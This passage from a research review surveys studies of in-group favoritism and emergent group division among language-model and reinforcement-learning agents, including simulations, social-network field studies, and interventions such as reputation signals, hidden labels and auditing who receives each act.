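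Scarcity didn't increase the bias either, although theories of group conflict predict that competition for resources should. Some of the decrease in bias may be mechanical, because the program turned generous acts into neutral ones. But Llama 3.1 rarely used the limited acts, and its difference in compliments still fell from 11.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so the models' choices changed as well. Lee's version of scarcity also didn't make the groups compete, because each agent had its own limit and one group's gain didn't reduce what was available to the other.

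### Why a log of acts can look fair

Suppose an agent meets ten insiders and ten outsiders and compliments eight of each. Later, it meets the same number of each but compliments nine insiders and seven outsiders. The agent has become biased, but a log that only counts acts by type will contain 16 compliments and four neutral acts both times. The change would be visible only if the log also included who received each act.

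Something similar happened in Lee's simulation. When labels became visible, the share of any one type of act changed by at most 0.6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 1.3 points for Gemma 2. The other four models changed by 3.4 to 9.8 points, mainly by shifting among compliments, cooperation and neutral acts. None of the six criticized or gossiped more. Outsiders mostly lost out because agents stayed neutral toward them instead of being friendly.

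In two consecutive turns, a Qwen3 agent described as "diplomatic and fair" met an outsider and then an insider. It trusted both at 0.50. It greeted the outsider politely and complimented the insider, and neither message would look discriminatory by itself.

The agents' stated reasons only partly make up for not knowing the recipients. In the reasons Lee recorded, agents mentioned a group label in 7 to 31 percent of turns when labels were visible, and in about 1 percent or less when they were hidden. Some models mentioned the label more when dealing with insiders, others when dealing with outsiders.

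### When agreement builds trust

In Lee's simulation, agents only exchanged friendly or unfriendly acts. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models agents that also change their opinions. Each agent is a simple learning program that answers yes-or-no questions and keeps an estimate of every other agent's reliability. When one agent states its opinion, the listener updates its own opinion and its trust in the speaker.

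Let a be the probability, in the listener's view, that the statement is right, and d the probability that the speaker is unreliable. The listener expects to hear the statement with probability

Z = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d

The first part covers a true statement from a reliable speaker, and the second covers a false statement from an unreliable one. When Z is low, the statement is surprising, and the listener has to reconsider the opinion, the speaker or both. The table shows what happens in a simplified version where reliable speakers are always right and unreliable ones are always wrong.

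| Listener's view beforehand | Chance the statement is right, before and after | Chance the speaker is unreliable, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, trusts the speaker | 0.90 → 0.97 | 0.20 → 0.03 |
| Disagrees, trusts the speaker | 0.10 → 0.31 | 0.20 → 0.69 |
| Agrees, distrusts the speaker | 0.90 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.31 |
| Disagrees, distrusts the speaker | 0.10 → 0.03 | 0.80 → 0.97 |

Agents effectively imitate those they trust and do the opposite of those they distrust. Agreeing with a trusted speaker strengthens both the opinion and the trust, while disagreeing with a distrusted one strengthens both the disagreement and the distrust. Disagreeing with a trusted speaker or agreeing with a distrusted one is unstable, so pairs of agents tend to end up either agreeing and trusting each other or disagreeing and distrusting each other.

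To test whether language models learn in a similar way, Caticha and colleagues ran two experiments on GPT-5.6 Luna. In the first, the model answered questions about fictional archives, such as which of two canal locks opened earlier. It saw six records and an analyst's history of correct answers. The researchers then measured how much contrary evidence it took to change the model's answer, with and without a statement from the analyst. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7 percent of 550 measurements.

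In the second experiment, the model rated how sound another agent's judgment was before and after that agent made a new statement. The rating changed in the predicted direction in 86.0 percent of 712 cases. This experiment is the more revealing one because the prompt contained no evidence of the other agent's accuracy. The model relied largely on whether the agent agreed with it.

Both experiments used one model at low reasoning effort, and Caticha and colleagues scaled the predicted changes to fit the data. The experiments therefore support the direction and pattern of the updates more than their size. They also tested single agents, and the study's populations consist of the simple learning programs, so it is still unknown whether language models would form the same camps.

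### Camps without a bias, and a bias that moves the camps

Without any group bias, the simulated populations split into two camps. In eight runs with 400 agents, opinions and trust started out random. By the end, agents agreed with and trusted members of their own camp, and disagreed with and distrusted the other. Small differences at the start determined which camp each agent joined. The agents also had arbitrary labels, A or B, but these were unrelated to the camps.

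This is a strong example of division arising from interaction alone, but it isn't favoritism based on a label. Agents have a reason to trust their camp, since its members agree with them. Caticha and colleagues then built a label bias into some agents, which perceived more agreement than there was when the speaker shared their label and less when the speaker didn't. They also tried a bias toward the other label. Varying how strong and how common the bias was produced four outcomes.

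| Bias the researchers added | Whom agents trust | How opinions divide |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Members of their own camp, whatever their label | Into two camps unrelated to labels |
| Toward insiders, in most agents | Agents with the same label | By label |
| Toward insiders, strong but in only some agents | Mostly agents with the same label | Into camps unrelated to labels |
| Toward outsiders, in many agents | Mostly agents with the other label | Into no clear camps |

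The second outcome matters most for in-group favoritism. The labels contain no information about the questions, but the bias leads agents to move toward insiders' opinions and away from outsiders' until the two groups hold different opinions. Even an unbiased agent can then use the labels to help predict whether two agents will agree.

When only some agents are biased, the unbiased agents maintain opinion camps that include agents with different labels. In one case, where half the agents were strongly biased, the correlation between opinion and label was 0.03, and it stayed there when the researchers made the run 2,000 times as long. When every agent had a weaker bias, the correlation was about 0.60. Whether opinions follow labels can therefore depend more on how common a bias is than on how strong it is.

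Favoring outsiders doesn't produce two opposing camps. Suppose two A agents distrust each other but both trust the same B agent. If the B agent shares its opinions with both, they should come to agree, which would lead them to trust each other. These relationships conflict, so no consistent division forms. A bias toward insiders has an advantage in this model because it fits the tendency of agreement and trust to form closed groups.

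General tolerance had the opposite effect from group bias. When enough agents perceived extra agreement with everybody, trust spread and the population reached a consensus, whereas distrust became widespread when they perceived less agreement with everybody. As in Gray and colleagues' model, whether a population divides depends partly on how willing its agents are to trust anyone.

### From a shared word to a tag

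Language models can also develop different habits without any label bias. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes the word game that Barrie and Törnberg criticized. Its 24 agents played in random pairs, each choosing one of ten letters and remembering only its last five games. With three of the four models, the whole population agreed on one letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

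Some letters won more often than others, even when single agents had no clear preference between them. With the letters Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first game and 48.7 percent in their second, but 56.3 percent in their third. By then they were responding differently to equivalent histories. After failing with M and then Q, agents chose M 84.8 percent of the time, but after failing with Q and then M, they chose Q only 45.1 percent of the time. This asymmetry made M slightly more common, so agents playing M succeeded more often and kept using it.

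The "collective bias" in this study is a preference for a word, not for a group. It could still lead to favoritism if two groups settled on different words and agents then used the words to decide whom to deal with. Group size affects how likely the groups are to settle on different words. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* simulated populations of GPT-4o agents choosing between two words. The table shows how often the stronger word won and the resulting chance that two separate groups of the same size would choose different words.

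| Agents in the group | Stronger word wins | Two groups choose different words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0% |

As in Tanaka's experiments, chance matters mainly in small groups. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Populations built from different models could settle on different conventions, whatever their size. When choosing between "her" and "his", populations of Qwen and Phi agents tended to agree on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations tended to agree on "his", even though single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences. Agents might therefore be able to tell which model another agent runs on from the convention it follows, without being told.

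Once two such groups meet, agents could come to prefer partners who use their own word, as Efferson, Lalive and Fehr's players came to prefer partners with their own shape. But Ashery and colleagues found that when an agent's first game failed, it switched to its partner's word about 97 percent of the time, so frequent contact could merge the conventions before agents learn to avoid the other group. The robot results suggest that separate conventions last longer when agents rarely meet outsiders and readily refuse to interact.

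A preference for partners with the same word would count as in-group favoritism only if it carried over to a task where the word doesn't matter, such as dividing points between two strangers. Neither study of the word game tested this, and both used populations where any two agents could meet.

### AI agents on their own social networks

Agents now interact on public platforms as well as in laboratories, so these processes can be studied outside designed games. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Agents adopted the norms of particular communities and objected when others broke them, including agents from other communities. Hostile posts early in a discussion led to more conflict in later replies. But agents rarely escalated personal disputes and usually stopped engaging instead.

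*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found less socialization on the same platform. Agents interacted a lot but ignored feedback and did not adapt to the agents they talked to. The content of their posts seemed to depend mainly on their underlying model or initial prompt. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. An agent can adopt a community's style of interaction without changing what it writes about. But if agents mostly keep their original habits, similarity within a community is weak evidence of imitation.

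*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined AI agents called Chirpers. Posts by agents in the same community of followers were 1.22 times as similar as posts by two random agents. This result has the same problem, because the agents might have become alike by influencing one another or might have followed agents that were already similar. The title of *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of distinct writing styles in communities of AI agents, suggests the second explanation.

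Network structure also can't show whether agents favor their own group. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that Moltbook was more clearly divided into communities than the number of connections per agent would predict. But agents could form such communities by discussing the same subjects, without treating outsiders worse.

No field study appears to have measured in-group favoritism directly. A direct test would compare how the same agent responds to similar posts by members of its own community and by outsiders, ideally with the community names swapped at random. The objections recorded in *MoltNet* would be a good place to start. If agents criticized outsiders more often than insiders for breaking the same norm, that would be evidence of favoritism, whereas equal criticism would suggest that they were responding to the violation regardless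 of who committed it.

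## Interventions that reduce group bias

Group bias depends on conditions that designers can often change, such as what agents know about one another, whom they meet and whose behavior they copy. The table lists the main causes of bias and ways to counter them.

| Cause of the bias | Intervention | Evidence | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color stands in for a partner's unknown quality | Mark partners that cooperated | Reinforcement-learning agents | A false mark misleads everyone who relies on it |
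| Neighbors of the same color are usually relatives | Move agents around | Grid simulation | Too much movement ends cooperation |
| Groups excuse members that refuse outsiders | Judge such refusals like any others | Equations and reinforcement-learning agents | Everyone needs access to reputations |
| Agents copy mostly from insiders | Let them copy from the whole population | Simulation | Prejudice is lower on average but varies more |
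| A label prompts favoritism | Hide the label | Language-model agents | Cooperation that relied on the label may collapse |
| Agents follow a biased history | Start with even-handed behavior | Language-model agents with scripted histories | The effect may not last in live play |

### Showing who cooperates

In *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues trained reinforcement-learning agents where color predicted a partner's quality, then tested whether a more direct signal of quality would stop them from relying on color. Six players cross a river eight times to reach apples, and each boat needs two rowers, who can each paddle or flail. *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, gives the exact rules. If both rowers paddle, the boat moves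 one cell every three time steps. If either flails, the boat has only a 10 percent chance of moving a cell, and a partner who is paddling loses 0.5 points. Unlike in the donation game, nobody gains by letting down a cooperative partner, so the main problem is finding one.

Every player is purple or teal and wears a small badge that identifies it for all eight races. Half of the potential partners always paddle, and half always flail. The researchers varied how well color predicted a partner's behavior during training. They then froze each trained agent's weights and tested the agent among new partners whose color did not predict their behavior.

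In the first race, an agent can choose a partner only by color. By the eighth, it could have learned which badges belong to good rowers, and the earlier version's formulas show how much this helps. Suppose half the partners paddle, and an agent that paddles earns 3 points with a paddler and 0 with a flailer. Over eight races, it averages 12 points if it chooses by color alone, about 21 if it also leaves bad partners, and 22.5 if it also watches the other boats.

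The study measures discrimination with an index based on how often an agent rows with each kind of partner:

D = |PC − PD| + |TC − TD| − |PC − TC| − |PD − TD|

PC is the share of races with purple cooperators, PD is the share with purple defectors, and TC and TD are the corresponding shares for teal players. An agent that rows with purple players 80 percent of the time, whether or not they cooperate, scores 0 + 0 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.6. An agent that rows with cooperators 80 percent of the time, whatever their color, scores +0.6.

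Without an intervention, the agents still had a negative index on average in the eighth race. The more strongly color had predicted behavior in training, the more negative the index was. Agents without a memory did worst, but memory didn't solve the problem. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that the habit reinforces itself because once purple partners seem better, an agent rows mostly with them and gets little practice at judging individuals.

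The intervention put a crown on every player that had paddled for at least 75 percent of its rowing in the latest race. The crown faded soon after the race in the weakest version and lasted until players chose their next partners in the strongest. With the strongest version, the average index in the eighth race became positive at every level of training bias except the highest, where the crown had added no information because color had predicted behavior perfectly during training. Results in the first race hardly changed because no player had earned a crown yet.

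The crown can work without removing an agent's preference for a color. Suppose an agent picks purple partners 90 percent of the time when it has no better information, and stays with a good partner one time in three, about as often as the trained agents did. In the study's mathematical model, this agent's index settles at about −0.60 if it can never spot cooperators. If it can spot them 80 percent of the time when it needs a new partner, the index settles at +0.72 with the same underlying preference for purple.

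These crowns were always accurate, so the results are an upper limit. The researchers warn that a signal that is inaccurate or controlled by a malicious actor could do harm. They also suggest that developers could add such signals to deployed systems without fully retraining them. But their agents saw the crowns throughout training, and an agent that had never seen one would have no reason to follow it.

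The agents preferred whichever color had rowed better in training, even if it was the other group's, so their bias was not strictly in-group favoritism. But a visible record of each agent's behavior should also help when agents treat outsiders badly because they can't tell one from another, as in Montrey and Shultz's simulation.

### Moving agents around

On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, a neighbor's color predicts its behavior well because families stay together. In *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited*, De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) broke up these families by giving every agent a probability m of moving to a random empty cell at the end of each period.

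These agents also have a memory, which the original agents lacked. A group-based agent has one rule for its own color and another for other colors, while an individual-based agent ignores color and has a single rule. Each rule can be to always help, always refuse, return the last treatment received (tit for tat) or do the opposite of that treatment. Group-based agents respond to the last treatment they received from anyone in the partner's group, whereas individual-based agents respond to the last treatment they received from that particular partner.

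After 30,000 periods without movement, 75 percent of agents were group-based, and most of these helped agents of their own color and refused to help others. When the movement parameter m was above 0.02, about 80 percent were individual-based, and about 70 percent of those played tit for tat. Each result is an average of 100 runs.

This threshold is low. An agent has a 10 percent chance of dying in each period, so at m = 0.02 it moves an average of about 0.2 times in its life. De and colleagues explain that even this little movement mixes the colors. Agents meet more outsiders, and members of one group are less likely to share a strategy, so color becomes a poorer guide to behavior.

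Individual memory remains useful as long as neighbors meet repeatedly. From the model's death and movement rates, we calculate that two neighbors play an average of about 5.3 games together when nobody moves, 4.5 when the movement rate m is 0.02, and 2.9 when m is 0.1. When m was above 0.1, cooperation broke down and most agents refused to help.

Movement reduced favoritism without destroying cooperation because agents could judge each other individually rather than by group. Hammond and Axelrod's original agents could not do this, and scattering their offspring ended nearly all helping. A designer who mixes agents without giving them a way to recognize good partners may also lose nearly all cooperation.

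De and colleagues also compared US states. In states where a larger share of residents were born elsewhere, people were less likely to agree that Americans should always buy American products (a correlation of −0.65). This fits the simulation but supports it only weakly, because states differ in many other ways and a preference for domestic products is a poor measure of how someone treats a stranger. The researchers add that movement might not reduce favoritism if agents move to be near their own group.

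### Judging refusals by the same rule

In Whitaker and colleagues' model, prejudice survived because groups excused their members' refusals to help outsiders. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, examined the effects of other rules. Everyone can see whether an agent's reputation is good or bad, and a rule assigns the donor a new reputation after each donation game. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under four well-known rules.

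| Rule | Helps a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a good agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A population can use one rule for help within groups and another for help between groups, which gives 256 combinations. Agents can also consider both reputation and group when deciding whom to help, so each group has 16 possible strategies.

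Smit and Santos calculated which of the 65,536 combinations of rules and strategies are stable, meaning that no agent could gain by switching strategies. They set the majority at 90 percent of the population and the benefit of helping at five times its cost. In 256 of the stable combinations, one for each pair of rules, nobody helps anyone. In 18 of the other 96, both groups ignore group membership, and in 10, both discriminate. In the remaining 68, the majority discriminates and the minority helps nobody. Cooperation can therefore easily be both stable and unequal, although these counts don't measure how often a population would reach each outcome.

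The results also show that discrimination by one group can't be stable if the other group is cooperative and all its members keep ignoring group membership.

Smit and Santos simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents that began with random preferences and learned from their own payoffs over 250,000 games. They measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's. They measured cooperation separately, because a population in which nobody helps can be perfectly fair by this measure.

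Stern Judging, a reputation rule, produced high levels of cooperation within and between groups when it was applied equally to insiders and outsiders. An agent that refuses to help an outsider with a good reputation gets a bad reputation itself, and can then lose help from its own group. Refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation does not harm the refuser's reputation, so agents can still protect themselves from free riders.

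Mixed rules were less reliable. Smit and Santos (2024), in *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity*, report that Stern Judging within groups and Image Scoring between them sometimes led to fair cooperation but often benefited only the majority. Group sizes may explain this. If partners are random, a majority agent meets outsiders in about 10 percent of its games, and a minority agent in about 92 percent. The minority's reputations therefore depend mostly on the rule for outsiders, and under Image Scoring a minority agent can't refuse to help an outsider with a bad reputation without getting a bad reputation itself.

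Even under Stern Judging, when helping brought a smaller benefit relative to its cost, cooperation depended on how many agents began with a strategy of helping anyone in good standing, regardless of group. The model assumes that reputations are public and groups are fixed.

This is early work, and later studies have mostly developed the reputation system rather than the comparison between groups. According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), researchers have begun to replace fixed strategies with learned reputation policies. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that, in a population without groups, learning agents can sustain cooperation under all of the "leading eight" reputation rules if they can almost always see reputations and γ > c/b, where γ is the weight they give to future rewards. With b = 3 and c = 1, a reward one step away must count for more than a third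 as much as an immediate one.

*Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* criticizes Smit and Santos's approach for using fixed rules made for one game, and instead lets language-model agents judge one another through open-ended gossip, which is more flexible. In Nakamura and Masuda's model, however, sharing information within groups produced favoritism, so gossip could bring it back if it circulates mainly within groups. Language models in donation games developed only something like Image Scoring on their own, so a designer who wanted Stern Judging would probably have to supply it.

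### Hiding labels from language models

Hiding labels has the most direct evidence of any intervention for language-model agents. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice and colleagues had 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families play two games in which all agents shared one goal. In one game, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader, and in the other, they had to agree on whom to remove. Each round, every agent voted and sent a message to two others of its choice.

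Factions, meaning clusters of agents that shared a label and tended to adopt one another's votes, formed in none of the 12 experiments where family names were hidden. They formed in all 24 experiments where agents could see family names, including the 12 where the names were false. They also formed when colors replaced the names. With false names, the factions mostly followed the announced family and not the real one, so a shared writing style can't explain them.

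Visible labels also made the groups less effective. On average, agents needed 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens, and their success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent. In a version with difficult science questions, groups with visible labels gave about a tenth fewer correct answers.

Hiding labels therefore improved performance in these games, but agents could support each other without reducing their own reward. On Hammond and Axelrod's grid, cooperation collapsed without visible tags when agents had to give up a lot to help. Apparently no one has run a comparable test with language models, so designers should check whether cooperation depends on a label before removing it.

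Some labels also carry useful information. If one model family writes better code, hiding its name could send work to the wrong agent. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend telling agents only about relevant abilities, while the program that coordinates them keeps the family names for assigning work and investigating problems.

Hiding labels isn't enough if agents remember who belongs to which group, as Chen's test with new codes showed. Giving every agent a new name for each task would prevent this, but it would also erase the individual records that help agents judge one another fairly. It may be better to keep the names and delete group labels from both the stored history and the current prompt, though agents might still work out the groups from who tends to help whom.

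When agents need to see identities, a designer can tell them to disregard that information. Lei and colleagues tested three prompts on GPT-4o agents with personas. The first told the agent to judge arguments only by their logic, the second made it build the best case for each view and then attack it, and the third added two imaginary advisers, "The Logician" and "The Skeptic". The first prompt reduced the bias most and requires the least computation, but the test covered only one model and questions with correct answers. The prompt may not help with tasks like dividing points between two strangers, where there are no arguments to judge.

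Developers could also act earlier, by removing biased sentences from training data. This worked for Hu and colleagues' small model, but it would be much harder with a large model's full training data.

### Changing what language models see others do

Showing individual records reduces group bias in most of Chen's models, but the smallest models still follow the group. Information that doesn't describe behavior may also help. In another of Chen's experiments, GPT-4.1-mini agents favored their own group by 6.7 points when everyone's wealth was hidden and by 4.0 when it was visible.

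However, records can put newcomers at a disadvantage. When agents allocated points between an established group member and one that had just joined, those running on 11 of 15 models gave the established member about 9 points and the newcomer about 1. A system that relies on records therefore needs a way for newcomers to build them, such as a guaranteed share of early tasks.

Starting with even-handed behavior is promising, since Chen's models showed little or no favoritism after a scripted history of even splits. But Chen measured favoritism in single decisions right after the script. Models that respond strongly to group labels might go back to favoring their own group over many live rounds, especially if labels stay visible. A longer experiment could test this by scripting the first ten rounds and letting the agents play the next fifty. It should also include a few free riders, since agents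 that have learned to split everything evenly might keep giving to partners that never give back.

Another option, based on Stern Judging, is for a group to object when a member turns away a deserving outsider. No experiment appears to have tested this with language models, but Chen found that they follow their group's view of misconduct. When a member cheated, nearly all agents on most models gave up a point to distance themselves from the cheating. When the rest of the group excused it, the share fell to 44 percent on GPT-4.1 and 8 percent on o3. Agents could likewise tolerate discrimination if their group excused it.

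Mixing partners across groups has weaker support. Contact with outsiders reduced bias in Köster and colleagues' learning agents, and both contact and learning from the whole population reduced prejudice in Whitaker and colleagues' simulation. But Lee's language-model agents always met random partners and still came to trust insiders more when labels were visible. Contact probably helps only if agents respond to what their partners do, and a label can affect their decisions before they have learned anything. Letting new agents copy strategies from every group has not been tested in language models with group labels, and it could spread one group's bad habits to everyone.

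### Auditing who receives each action

An audit can show whether another intervention has reduced bias, though it doesn't reduce bias itself. Lee's results show why the audit has to record who receives each act as well as its type. The simplest audit compares how agents treat insiders and outsiders in similar situations.

In systems where agents mainly exchange opinions, designers could use the measure from *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. For each pair of agents, they calculate the share of messages after which the recipient adopts the sender's choice in the next round. They then divide the average share for pairs with the same label by the average for pairs with different labels. For example, averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give a ratio of 1.5. To test whether chance could explain the result, they shuffle the labels many times and count how often the new ratio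 is at least as high as the original.

This measure needs only an ordinary log of messages and decisions, plus a list of labels that the agents never have to see. A high ratio isn't proof of favoritism, since agents from one model family might agree because they reason alike. The audit should therefore also include runs with hidden or shuffled labels.

Asking agents what they would do is a poor substitute for observing what they do. In one of Chen's experiments, another group mistreated the agents' own group while a neutral third group was available. None of the GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra agents said they would leave their group, but all of them switched when they could do so by giving up 3 of their 10 points.
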